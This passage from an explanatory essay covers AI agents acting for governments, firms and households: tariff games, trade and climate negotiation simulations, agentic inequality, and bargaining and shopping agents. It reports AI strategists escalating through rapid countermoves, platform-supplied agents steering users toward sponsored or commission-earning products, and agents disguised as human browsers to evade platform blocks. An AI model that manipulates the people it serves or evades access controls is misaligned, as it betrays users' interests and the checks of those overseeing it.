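| **Country A keeps free trade** | No change for either | A loses $250 million, B gains $150 million |
| **Country A imposes a 25% tariff** | A gains $150 million, B loses $250 million | Each loses $100 million |

A and B are each $150 million better off with a tariff than without one, whatever the other does. Two agents that each maximise this year's national income will therefore both recommend tariffs, and both countries will lose $100 million. More capable agents would not avoid this outcome, because neither agent has made a mistake.

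*Trade Wars with Trade Deficits* (2024) used a genetic algorithm, not a language model, to set American and Chinese tariffs in 22 sectors. A genetic algorithm is a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. It found rates at which neither country could do better by changing its tariff in any single sector.

Repeated dealing can restore cooperation, through the same kind of threat that let the two drinks companies keep their prices high. If A's tariff would end free trade for good, A gains $150 million in the first year and loses $100 million in every later year. By the same calculation as for the drinks companies, cooperation holds if each government values a dollar next year at more than 60 cents now, which means a discount factor above 0.6. Unlike the drinks companies' restraint, which hurt their customers, restraint over tariffs benefits both countries.

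As with pricing agents, the threat is weak if one side is short-sighted, as a government facing an election may be, or cannot see what the other is doing. It also fails if both governments know when their dealings will end, since neither has a reason to hold back in the last year. A small country also has little to threaten a large one with, because its tariffs barely move world prices and mostly hurt its own buyers.

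In the 2025 trade war, the threat did not prevent large tariff increases. Pujolas and Rossbach calculate that the average American import tariff rose from 2 per cent in 2016 to 19.5 per cent at the start of 2026, while the average tariff on American exports rose from 6 to 9 per cent. In their model, these changes bring in an extra $364 billion a year in tariff revenue but leave the United States $110 billion and other countries $394 billion worse off. A fifth of the American rates were so high that lowering them would have increased revenue.

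These figures are long-run estimates from a model that assumes perfectly competitive markets, so the exact amounts are uncertain. The model's result on retaliation is clearer. If a partner matched the American tariff, nearly all of the American gain would disappear, and the losses would grow as the United States entered tariff disputes with more partners.

### Six agents bargain over trade

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tests how language-model agents bargain when each works for its own country. Six invented countries trade for five simulated years. Each agent knows its own country's shortages and export targets but has to infer the other countries'. Once a year, the agents negotiate in pairs and can sign deals that change a tariff or give a supplier a fixed share of a market. Each quarter, the simulation calculates how much exporters can deliver and updates every economy.

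Each agent tries to raise its own country's Economic Health Index. Growth and the trade balance each make up 20 per cent of the index. Unemployment, inflation, progress towards export targets and progress towards import targets make up 15 per cent each.

A deal between two countries also affects countries outside it. Suppose a country buys 20 per cent of its machinery from supplier A, 50 per cent from B and 30 per cent from C, and A negotiates a guaranteed share of 40 per cent. B and C have to split the remaining 60 per cent in their old proportions, so B's share falls to 37.5 per cent and C's to 22.5 per cent. Their loss is an externality in the broad sense that Korinek and Balwit use. B and C cannot look for new deals until talks reopen the following year.

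Kong and colleagues compared five types of agent over 100 games. In each game, one type ran three countries and another ran the other three.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Final index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| Adaptive agent | 85% | 68.8 |

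The adaptive agent keeps a record of how its deals turned out and a profile of each opponent, and uses both to plan the next talks. It reached deals only slightly more often than the other language-model agents, but its deals were worth more. In one example, an agent whose machinery exports were 24 per cent below target won a broad promise of market access, which reduced the shortfall only to 21 per cent. A narrower deal that set a specific market share and tariff reduced it to 10 per cent.

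Learning from results also helped the adaptive agent from one game to the next. Its index rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 consecutive games, while a version that kept no memory between games reached only 65.2. If real trade agents improved in the same way, a ministry that started using one early would have a more experienced negotiator than its trading partners.

The scores measure only how well each type of agent did for its own countries. The adaptive agent finished 11.7 points ahead of the basic language model. Some of that lead may have come from trade that would not otherwise have happened, and some at the expense of countries in the position of B and C. Kong and colleagues do not report how much third countries lost, so the experiment does not establish how much of the gain was a sectional advantage.

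A country's score on the index falls if it runs a large trade surplus or deficit, or if it exports more than the target, so the agents have less reason to seize markets than a ministry focused on exports might have. Kong and colleagues present the simulation as a test of agents, not a forecast, and say that the index does not measure welfare. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

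### Promises that nobody enforces

Climate talks have the same structure as a tariff war, because each country pays for its own emission cuts while everyone shares the benefit. The RICE-N simulation combines the two problems. It divides the world into regions, each with a learning agent that negotiates over emissions, trades with other regions and sets tariffs. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022), which introduces the simulation, points out that no central authority can make the regions keep their agreements.

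Three years later, *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of negotiation. In one, pairs of regions exchanged proposals. The other was modelled on climate clubs, whose members agree to cut emissions and put tariffs on goods from countries that don't. Both slowed warming considerably for a small loss of production, and spread the cost of the cuts more evenly than no negotiation did.

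A club of this kind needs tariffs that hurt outsiders. Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, ran an early version of RICE-N thousands of times and found that tariffs had almost no effect on the regions they targeted. A tariff reduced what the importing region consumed but left the exporting region's score unchanged, whereas foreign suppliers of motors in the earlier example lost $250 million. The region that imposed the tariff lost up to 6.5 per cent of its score, and every region did better with no trade at all. A government that relied on this version for advice would have concluded that tariffs harm only the country imposing them.

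Renting and colleagues also objected that the early version of the simulation enforced agreements by blocking any action that would break them. This made an untrained negotiator appear to do better than a trained one. Real states can always break agreements, and the critics argued that a simulation should penalize this instead of making it impossible.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) tested penalties of different sizes. Four identical countries made promises to each other and chose their climate policies every year for 70 years. The table shows their combined costs from climate damage and climate policy, on an arbitrary scale.

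| Penalty for breaking a promise | Combined cost over three runs | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 to 89.5 | Not applicable |
| Low | 85.1 to 85.9 | 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | 85.3 to 85.6 | None |
| High | 85.7 to 88.5 | None |

If all four countries had made the same fixed effort every year, their combined cost would have been 87.1. The agents' combined cost was higher than this when nobody enforced their promises, because each country could gain by doing less. When one country cut back while the others kept up the fixed effort, its own cost fell from 21.78 to 21.69, but the combined cost rose from 87.1 to 87.3.

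Low and medium penalties brought the cost below that of equal effort. With a high penalty, the agents kept their promises by agreeing to less effort. The average effort they agreed to never rose above 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.83 with the medium penalty.

Without penalties, the agents did not cooperate over 70 years of repeated dealing, even though they could see each other's emissions. One likely reason is that a country that pollutes more to punish another also harms itself and everyone else, whereas it can aim a tariff at a single offender. The learning agents may also have failed to find a cooperative strategy that existed. The results come from four identical countries and three runs per penalty, so they are better evidence about how enforcement works than about how large a real penalty should be. The results with penalties also depend on someone being able to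 impose them.

### Strategy at machine speed

Agents that act for governments could respond to each other much faster than ministries do, which in theory should help prevent conflict. If country B took a year to retaliate against country A's tariff, A would gain $150 million in the meantime. If B's agent retaliated within a day, A would gain only about $400,000 and would have little reason to impose the tariff.

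In *AI as Strategist* (2026), Michael Mazarr of the policy institute RAND gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategy scenarios, had them react to one another's moves, and discussed the lessons with them. The exercises suggested a future in which agents make dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict.

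Quick retaliation deters cheating only if the agents can recognise cheating. Suppose A introduces a safety test for imported batteries, which might protect the public or A's manufacturers. If B's agent assumes the test is protectionist and retaliates, A's agent will see an unprovoked attack and respond in turn. The dispute could go through many rounds before an official on either side had read about the first one. Mazarr also worries that leaders would be afraid to take back control, because they would decide more slowly than the other side's agent.

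He calls his evidence anecdotal because it comes from a few scenarios and models. He also thinks leaders may never hand over strategic decisions completely. His experiments are a reason to test such agents carefully before using them, but they cannot show how often a real dispute would escalate.

### What governments leave to AI today

Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses AI for national gain. The fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue for future generations and was worth $2.1 trillion in March 2026. According to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*, about half of its 700 employees write their own AI tools with Claude. They use these tools to monitor the 7,000 companies the fund invests in, prepare for meetings and rehearse contract negotiations.

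People still make the fund's investment decisions. Its head of machine learning, Stian Kirkeberg, told Reuters that agents would eventually make some limited decisions under human supervision but were not yet doing so. Officials said the tools still made errors. The chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said the fund was generally cautious about automation but made an exception for using AI to analyse when to trade. That system affects the timing of trades, not the choice of companies.

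Better timing could save the fund money. *Attacking on all sides*, an article from the investment website Top1000funds, reports that Tangen expects AI to cut trading costs by $400 million a year, and that the fund had already saved close to $100 million. Saving $400 million a year would amount to about 2 cents for every $100 in the fund, or roughly $70 for each person in Norway.

Some of this saving makes nobody else poorer, such as the cost of trades the fund no longer needs to make. Another part is probably a transfer from faster trading firms, which earn less if the fund avoids trading when they could profit from its orders. That part benefits one group at another's expense, but the group is a whole population instead of the owners of one trading firm. Most Norwegians also benefit without having to buy or understand an agent of their own.

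Trade ministries could use agents to analyse offers or to negotiate. In Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026), the computer scientist Alex Pentland writes that most smaller countries want "sovereign" agents that they control themselves for trade, banking and public services, rather than the largest American models. His example is India's Citizen Stack, a set of public digital tools that other countries could adapt and that could form a shared trading area for AI agents. These are plans and hopes, and Pentland does not name a ministry that has let an agent negotiate a trade agreement.

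Whether an AI agent advises or acts on its own matters most when other countries may retaliate. If an agent recommends a 25 per cent tariff, a minister can ask how those countries will respond, or reject the tariff to protect an alliance. An agent with authority to change tariffs would consider retaliation and alliances only if its instructions or its model of the world included them.

### Competing over AI itself

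Governments also try to gain an advantage by supporting their own AI companies and limiting what foreign ones can buy. Aaronson (2025) reviews these policies in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* and finds them mainly in rich countries that already have strong AI industries.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China and Russia in 2022 and later widened the rules. The Netherlands limited exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, and Britain, Canada and Japan adopted controls of their own. In October 2024, the US Treasury restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Aaronson suggests one could call these beggar-thy-neighbour policies, a term the economist Joan Robinson used in 1937 for measures "designed to benefit one nation at the expense of the rest".

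China responded with its own measures. A 2022 directive told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. After the chip controls made computing more expensive, 17 Chinese cities promised AI start-ups vouchers to help pay for it. In October 2026, China drafted a list of AI technologies for export control. As with tariffs, each side's restrictions give the other a reason to add more.

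American officials defend the controls on security grounds, saying the rules target technologies with military uses and are not meant to hold back China's economy. The Treasury makes a similar argument about investment, saying it often brings management advice and access to skilled people as well as money, so it could help a rival develop its military, intelligence and cyber capabilities. The case has a sound economic basis. If selling a chip makes the seller's fellow citizens less safe, that danger is an externality, and a government has good reason to restrict the sale.

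A ban on exports is also a poor way to improve the terms of trade. A country that dominates the supply of advanced chips could tax exports and collect the money from foreign buyers, as the finance ministry did with its mineral. A ban raises no revenue, and the chipmakers lose the sales. A ban makes sense only if the government sees a benefit in the other country having fewer chips, whether for security or to stay ahead economically.

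The motive is hard to establish from outside, since the same chips can train a model for hospitals or for weapons. Pujolas and Rossbach tried to infer motives from American tariffs by estimating what weights on revenue and on each trading partner's welfare would make those tariffs the best choice. During 2025 the weight on Chinese welfare turned sharply negative, as if the United States were willing to accept some loss to make China poorer. This result concerns tariffs and assumes that the government chose them consistently, so it doesn't prove anything about chip controls.

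An agent's advice would depend heavily on whether its operator told it to maximise the country's income or its lead over a rival. Suppose one plan would add $2 billion to the country's income and $3 billion to the rival's, and another would cost the country $1 billion and the rival $5 billion. An agent maximising income would choose the first plan, which benefits both countries, while one maximising the lead would choose the second, which harms both.

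Subsidies are less clearly harmful to other countries. If a government helps pay for an AI service, foreign customers may pay less for it at the expense of that government's taxpayers, although foreign competitors lose business. Aaronson is more concerned about subsidies that shut foreigners out, such as European supercomputing centres that only European organisations can use. She is also concerned about countries too poor to compete. Saudi Arabia announced $40 billion for AI investment in 2024, a sum most countries cannot match.

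She also argues that these policies can backfire at home. Companies that no longer face foreign competition may charge more and innovate less. She cites a World Bank study that found American export controls had reduced innovation in both countries. Even if that is right, a government might accept slower innovation in exchange for security, so the disagreement is partly about how much the controls delay military uses.

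### Who gains inside the country?

National income can rise while some people in the country become worse off. In the motor example, the country gained $150 million, but its motor buyers lost $250 million. The treasury could repay them in full out of its $400 million and have $150 million left. If it used the money to cut taxes on company profits instead, the country's total gain would be the same, but the buyers would bear the loss.

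Kocherlakota (2025) notes in *Optimal Tariffs When Labor Income Taxes Are Distortionary* that the simple tariff formula assumes a government can raise money through lump-sum taxes, which take a fixed amount whatever people earn or buy. Real governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which can discourage work, so a dollar of tariff revenue may be worth more to them than the formula assumes. *A Dynamic Theory of Optimal Tariffs* extends the formula to economies where people differ and cannot fully insure themselves against bad luck. In such economies, the best tariff has to balance better terms of trade against efficient production, the sharing of risk and the distribution of income.

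GDP, the total value of what a country produces, also doesn't show who receives the income. The index in *TradeWar* similarly includes growth and unemployment but not wages or inequality. An agent that pursues either measure therefore has no reason to spread the gains widely rather than concentrate them.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of goal affects tax policy. In their simulated economy, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The more skilled agents earn much more per house, so they become builders and the rest mostly sell them materials. An AI planner sets income tax rates for each of ten years and divides the revenue equally among the agents. The agents and the planner all learn by trial and error, so the agents change how they work in response to the taxes, and the planner adjusts the taxes as their behaviour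 changes.

Production was always highest, and incomes least equal, without taxes. In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with the untaxed economy. The taxes are the better policy if the goal is to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, which rises by about 31 per cent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). A government that judged the same two policies by GDP would abolish the taxes.

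Even goals that both value equality can lead to different policies. Zheng and colleagues had the planner maximise either equality multiplied by productivity or a utilitarian measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes. The two goals led to similar taxes with four agents, but with ten, the planner set lower rates overall when maximising equality multiplied by productivity. The ranking of ordinary tax systems also depended on the goal. A system based on a standard economic formula always beat a simplified version of American federal income tax on the utilitarian measure, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity.

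A planner meant to help poorer people also has to predict how richer ones will react. In the four-agent economy, a higher tax on the second-highest income bracket directly affected only the most skilled builder. That builder then bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the two least skilled agents earned less from selling these materials. High earners also learned to move income between years to pay less tax.

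Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready to guide real policy because the simulation leaves out most of what people do and own. They also warn that someone could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and hide that decision behind an AI system's results. Publishing the planner's goal along with its recommendations would make this harder, because citizens could see whose income the goal counted.

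## Will ordinary people and small firms have agents to match those of the rich?

Anyone who can pay $20 a month can already use one of the strongest AI models on sale, and prices are falling. For many everyday tasks, even a much weaker agent is good enough. But a cheap agent is at a disadvantage against a company that can run thousands of agents, train them on its own data and decide which other agents may use its website. A consumer's agent may also favour whoever supplies it, or follow a ranking that somebody else controls.

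### Availability, quality and number

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents, or from inequality in the quality and number of agents people have.

An agent is available to someone only if it is legal and on sale in their country, they can afford it, and it works in their language. Its quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability and disposition. Disposition matters because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Quality also includes access to other systems, because an agent that cannot reach its user's bank account or a shop's checkout can only give advice.

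A user with many agents can try several approaches to a problem at once. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results, especially on harder tasks. Several mediocre agents can sometimes beat a single better one. Adding agents helps less if they are all alike, because they increasingly repeat each other's work.

People have always had unequal tools, but a tool needs someone to use it. An accountant with better software works faster but is still limited by the hours in a day, while someone with a hundred agents has something closer to a staff. Agents also compete directly with each other, so the value of one person's agent can depend on how good the other side's is.

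This difference makes earlier research on AI tools a poor guide. In several studies, AI assistants helped less experienced workers most, which narrowed the gap between them and their more experienced colleagues. Sharp and colleagues doubt that agents managing a whole process with little human help would have the same effect.

### What one agent costs, and what a thousand cost

Individuals usually pay for AI by subscription. In November 2026, AI Toolbox (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude at $20 a month for the Pro plan, $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra. Max allows five times as much use as Pro, and Ultra allows ten times Pro's weekly use. All three include Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable general-access model for technical work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Subscribers who can afford the higher plans therefore get more use of the same model, and Anthropic promises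 them priority at busy times.

OpenAI's plans differ more in quality. Yotta Labs (2026) reported in October that the $20 Plus plan offered GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest model, only in the company's work and coding tools. More expensive plans also included it in ordinary chats, up to a limit.

Businesses that build their own agents usually pay by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Suppose an agent compares insurance offers, reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000. A household has one agent that does one task of this size a day. A small firm has 10 agents and a large company has 1,000, and each of their agents does 440 such tasks a month. The table uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices.

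| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | One task | Household, per month | Small firm, per month | Large company, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.60 | $18 | $2,640 | $264,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2.40 | $72 | $10,560 | $1,056,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.00 | $90 | $13,200 | $1,320,000 |

The large company spends nearly 15,000 times as much as the household, but each task costs them the same. If Fable 5.2 would save $5 more than GPT-6 Sol on an insurance policy, it is worth the extra $1.80 to either of them. Most of the company's thousand agents are also busy with other customers, so they don't all bargain with one household. Having more agents matters more where people compete for attention or for something scarce, such as concert tickets. Sharp and colleagues warn that a well-funded group could swamp a public consultation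 with comments written by its agents.

Size is a bigger advantage when an improvement has a fixed cost. If the large company spends $1 million adapting its agents to its own contracts, the project adds about 19 cents to the cost of each task over a year. The same project would add $19 a task for the small firm and nearly $2,800 for the household. A software company could do the work once and sell the result to thousands of small firms, but only if their needs are similar.

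### Advantages that are not for sale

A large company's agents are better partly because of the data its business produces. A car dealer's agents may complete thousands of sales a month and learn which opening offers work, while most households buy a car only every few years. Sharp and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which private data improves a company's agents, better agents attract customers, and those customers generate more data. Data alone does not guarantee an advantage, because a company still has to train its agents to use it. In an experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, the sellers' agents that knew buyers' priorities got worse deals.

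Large companies also control many of the websites that other people's agents need, and even a very good household agent can't compare prices on a site that blocks it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which platforms ban agents in their terms of service and try to detect them, while developers make the agents behave more like humans. A senior manager at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access.

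*AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon et al., 2026) describes a court case on this question. The AI company Perplexity has a browser, Comet, that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued, arguing that the agent entered its store without permission while disguised as an ordinary browser, and a federal judge blocked the agent. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted the block on the grounds that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, but the case continues.

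Pattison and colleagues think people who are entitled to use a service should normally be free to send an agent. Amazon holds that a store may decide which software can access it. Some restrictions are legitimate, because automated visits cost money to serve and criminals also use bots. But a platform that profits from advertising also has a reason to keep out agents that ignore the adverts.

AI companies restrict access to some of their models as well. Claude Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic makes customers apply through a verification programme to use its advanced cybersecurity abilities, because criminals could use these for attacks. Ordinary users lose little outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6 per cent.

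Early access could matter more. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra went to a small group of trusted testers and partner organisations before paying subscribers could use it. A few weeks' lead makes little difference to someone filling in a tax return but could be valuable to a trading firm. Sharp and colleagues also suggest that governments might let their AI companies sell only weaker versions abroad, in which case foreign customers couldn't buy the strongest versions at any price.

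### Where a basic agent is good enough

The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. Anthropic says its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models cost less than half as much as the earlier Mythos Preview. It cut the price of this line by another 20 per cent in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol.

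The best available results may still become more expensive. CloudZero, which helps businesses track their computing costs, cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting cost about twice as much per task as its predecessor. The price per token had fallen, so the newer model must have used many more tokens. Rich users who always want the best answer may therefore pay more each year, while people content with last year's standard pay less.

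Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best commercial ones by some months. They protect users from a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws a model, as happened for a time with Fable 5. But Sharp and colleagues point out that running one well takes computers and engineers, and large organisations have more of both. People with few alternatives are also likely to depend more on their agents, so an interruption would hurt them most.

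A few months' lag matters little if the task is simple. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market with 200 renters, half of whom got an assistant. Every contract included an optional extra costing up to $12, which renters had to cancel online before a deadline to avoid paying. Renters without help cancelled in time on 36 per cent of rentals. This rose to 93 per cent with an assistant that only gave advice and 97 per cent with one that could also cancel the extra for them.

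The assistants were no more capable than the renters, since both ran on the same open-weight model. When compressed, that model fits on a good home graphics card. Renters without an assistant usually read the contract but often failed to act on it, and some never finished booking a car. The assistants were useful because they followed through, which does not require the best model on the market.

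Renters with an assistant would have saved $13.70 a day if sellers had not responded. But sellers lowered their fees and raised the basic daily price by about $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70.

Economists have long worried that this kind of response would hurt people without help, who pay the higher basic price and still miss the deadline. In the main simulation, renters without help paid 38 cents a day more, with a margin of error of 94 cents, so the effect may have been zero. In two other versions, where some or all of the participants followed fixed rules, they paid $3.60 and $5.60 more. Whether assistants raise costs for everyone else therefore depends largely on how sellers respond.

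Sellers could also defeat the assistants easily. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with an assistant cancelled in time on just 13 per cent of rentals. These results come from simulated customers, who read the small print on more than 80 per cent of days. Field research has found that at most about 1 per cent of real shoppers read it, so real people might gain more from an assistant that reads contracts for them.

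### Cheap bargaining for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier makes a more ambitious case for agents as equalisers. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from Coase's argument that people could settle many externalities by bargaining if bargaining were cheap. Today, only companies and rich people can afford lawyers for every dispute. Krier thinks negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies.

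Suppose a factory could earn an extra $500,000 a year by emitting more smoke. The smoke would do $80 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $800,000 in total. If the factory has a legal right to emit it, the residents could pay $50 each to prevent it, and each would be $30 better off. Organising 10,000 people would normally cost more than $30 each, so nobody tries. Krier imagines the residents' agents instantly forming a coalition and bargaining as a group.

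How well the residents do still depends on who holds the right at the start. If they have a right to clean air, the factory would have to offer them at least $800,000 to emit the smoke, and it would not do so. The air stays clean either way, but the residents keep the $500,000 they would otherwise have paid. Wealth also matters. If the residents could afford only $40 each, they would raise $400,000 and the factory would emit the smoke, even though it does more harm than good. Krier accepts both points, and would leave the initial rights to democratic decisions and settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments.

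People can still lie about what they want when communication is easy. When residents are selling their consent, Krier suggests that each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the group makes the developer or factory a single offer. Someone who asks for too much risks losing the deal. This works less well when the residents have to pay, because a resident who pretends not to mind the smoke gets clean air that the neighbours pay for.

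Krier argues that agents need not favour the rich, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a billionaire can benefit from running a thousand agents, which isn't true of carrying a thousand phones. Krier expects some people to need help at first and suggests publicly funded agents or computing credits for them. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) similarly hopes that agents will represent everyone faithfully and negotiate cheaply on their behalf.

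### Giving every agent the same budget

To keep wealth from influencing the bargaining, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that every user's agent receive the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time or access to a database. This adapts an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed as a model of fair distribution.

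For example, two users, Ana and Ben, each get 100 credits. Ana values a database at 70 credits and an hour of computing time at 30. Ben values the database at 40 and the computing time at 60. If both bid their full values and pay their bids, Ana gets the database and has 30 credits left, and Ben gets the computing time and has 40 left. Ana values her own result at 100 credits and Ben's at 70, while Ben values his own at 100 and Ana's at 70. Neither would swap, so the outcome passes what Dworkin called the envy test.

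Agents with equal budgets can still differ in skill. A skilled agent might guess that Ben will bid 40 for the database and win it for Ana with a bid of 41, leaving her 29 more credits for the next auction. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that better agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they win. The auction also doesn't help people who have no agent.

The scheme also depends on keeping dollars out, because if users could freely buy credits, the rich would soon have more of them. But agents need some link to the ordinary economy to be useful, so Tomašev and colleagues would regulate the exchange between credits and dollars. Equal budgets seem most practical for resources that a public body or platform already shares out, and much less practical for buying a house.

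### Companies get representatives too

In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that personal agents will protect ordinary people's influence, because companies and governments will have AI representatives too. Today, a company's lawyers and negotiators are human, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them. Once AI does the thinking on both sides, the result may depend on how much computing each side can buy.

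Companies also have more reason to pay. Suppose a customer has a $10,000 dispute with a company that faces 1,000 similar claims. The customer would be foolish to spend $50,000 on the best legal argument, but the company has $10 million at stake and can use the argument against every claimant.

Kulveit also worries about coordination. A company can design its agents to share information and pursue one goal, while individuals' agents work for people who want different things. Krier's coalitions are a partial answer. The 1,000 customers could pool their information, combine their claims and spend as much on the argument as the company does. Manchon and his co-authors report that Consumer Reports and another group needed 437 volunteers to show that the grocery service Instacart was charging shoppers different prices for the same goods. At one shop, the price of a dozen eggs ranged from $3.99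 to $4.79. Linked shopping agents could run that check every day. Coalitions are harder to form when people's interests conflict, as tenants' and homeowners' often do over new housing.

The bargaining experiments described earlier mostly support Kulveit's first worry, because the stronger model usually got the better deal. His objection applies less to tasks where nobody is competing. A correctly completed benefit claim is worth the same to a family however good the government's agents are. Kulveit thinks people are better off with AI representatives than without them, but he believes preserving people's influence will also require something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

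### Whose agent is it?

In the cases so far, the household's agent has served the household's interests. But many shoppers will use an agent supplied by a platform. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models such a platform, which earns commission on two products it hosts but not on a third sold elsewhere. If the assistant recommends the third product, the shopper may save money, but the platform loses a commission.

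Shoppers can't easily tell whether an assistant is steering them. Manchon and his co-authors note that someone searching a shop's website can scroll past the sponsored products, whereas an agent returns a short list and doesn't show what it left out. People with the least money may be the most exposed to advertisers' influence. The free and $8 versions of ChatGPT carried adverts in the United States in April 2026, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026). Adverts give the supplier a reason to serve advertisers as well as users, even if it doesn't sell recommendations.

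*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose sponsored e-books far more often when a chatbot promoted them than when search results merely displayed them prominently. When the researchers offered a choice between keeping the book and taking $1, they found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued their books less, so the experiments did not establish that the persuasion left people worse off.

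Even a loyal agent can fail its user if others learn how to influence it. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform with six sellers and an AI agent that shopped for consumers. A consumer's gain, measured as the product's quality minus its price, ranged from 0.41 for the best product to -0.12 for the worst. The agent favoured products that were near the top of the list, had badges, or had descriptions written to influence it. Affonso set these biases using published tests of language models and human shoppers.

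The platform learned to rank products, and sellers learned how to describe them and how much to bid for a good position. Both used the same trial-and-error method as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs.

| Who learns | Consumers' average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

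The platform earned money from the winning seller's bid, so it learned to put high bidders first, and the agent followed its ranking. When the platform ranked products by quality, the sellers' efforts helped consumers, because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. When both the platform and the sellers learned, the harm was more than double the 17.4 per cent that the two separate effects would suggest (27.0 − 9.6). The platform and the sellers never communicated. Unlike the two drinks companies, neither had to punish the other to keep the arrangement going.

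The size of the loss depends heavily on how Affonso built the agent, which was a formula rather than a real language model. Without its biases, the agent would have chosen the best product only 5 or 6 per cent more often than the worst. It did well in the fair market largely because the platform listed the best products first. In a test that tripled the weight the agent gave to quality, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

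Real agents seem to vary in how much they favour the top of a list. Under Affonso's formula, an agent would choose a product in fourth place about a quarter as often as an identical one in first. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found a much weaker effect across the models it tested, with a hotel in fourth place only 3.6 percentage points less likely to be recommended than one in first. Most models were nearly neutral, but one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

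*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that an AI shopper picked the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials. The bias was almost total when the shopper worked from images. Sellers can also influence an agent with endorsements. When GPT-4o, now an old model, was choosing headphones, an endorsement from an authority made up for a price about 20 per cent higher.

Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal, because users will abandon those that serve someone else. But users would have to notice the disloyalty, and the participants in Project Deal did not seem to notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. A household could pay for an independent agent that earns no commission, but the agent would still have to choose from lists that the platform ranks. Checking the agent's choices would help only partly. When Affonso's simulated consumers overrode half of their agent's recommendations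 and chose for themselves, they still lost about 15 per cent of their gains.

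## How much of the gain goes to the owners of AI?

AI can raise wages by making people's work more valuable, or lower them by doing the work instead. In the past, production has mostly required both machines and workers, which kept owners from taking an ever larger share of income. Economists disagree about whether that will last. American workers' share of business output fell to a record low in 2026, but most of the decline came before modern AI. Most of the owners' gain goes to a small group, because the richest 1 per cent of Americans hold more than half of the country's wealth in shares.

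### Dividing output between workers and owners

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and companies. Economists often model the split with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour and *K* is effective capital, which counts a machine that does the work of two old ones as two machines. The weight *a* reflects how much production relies on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily companies can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, companies use about σ per cent more machines per worker.

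In competitive markets, workers and machines each earn what the last one hired adds to output, which gives:

capital share / labour share = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (*K* / *L*)^ρ

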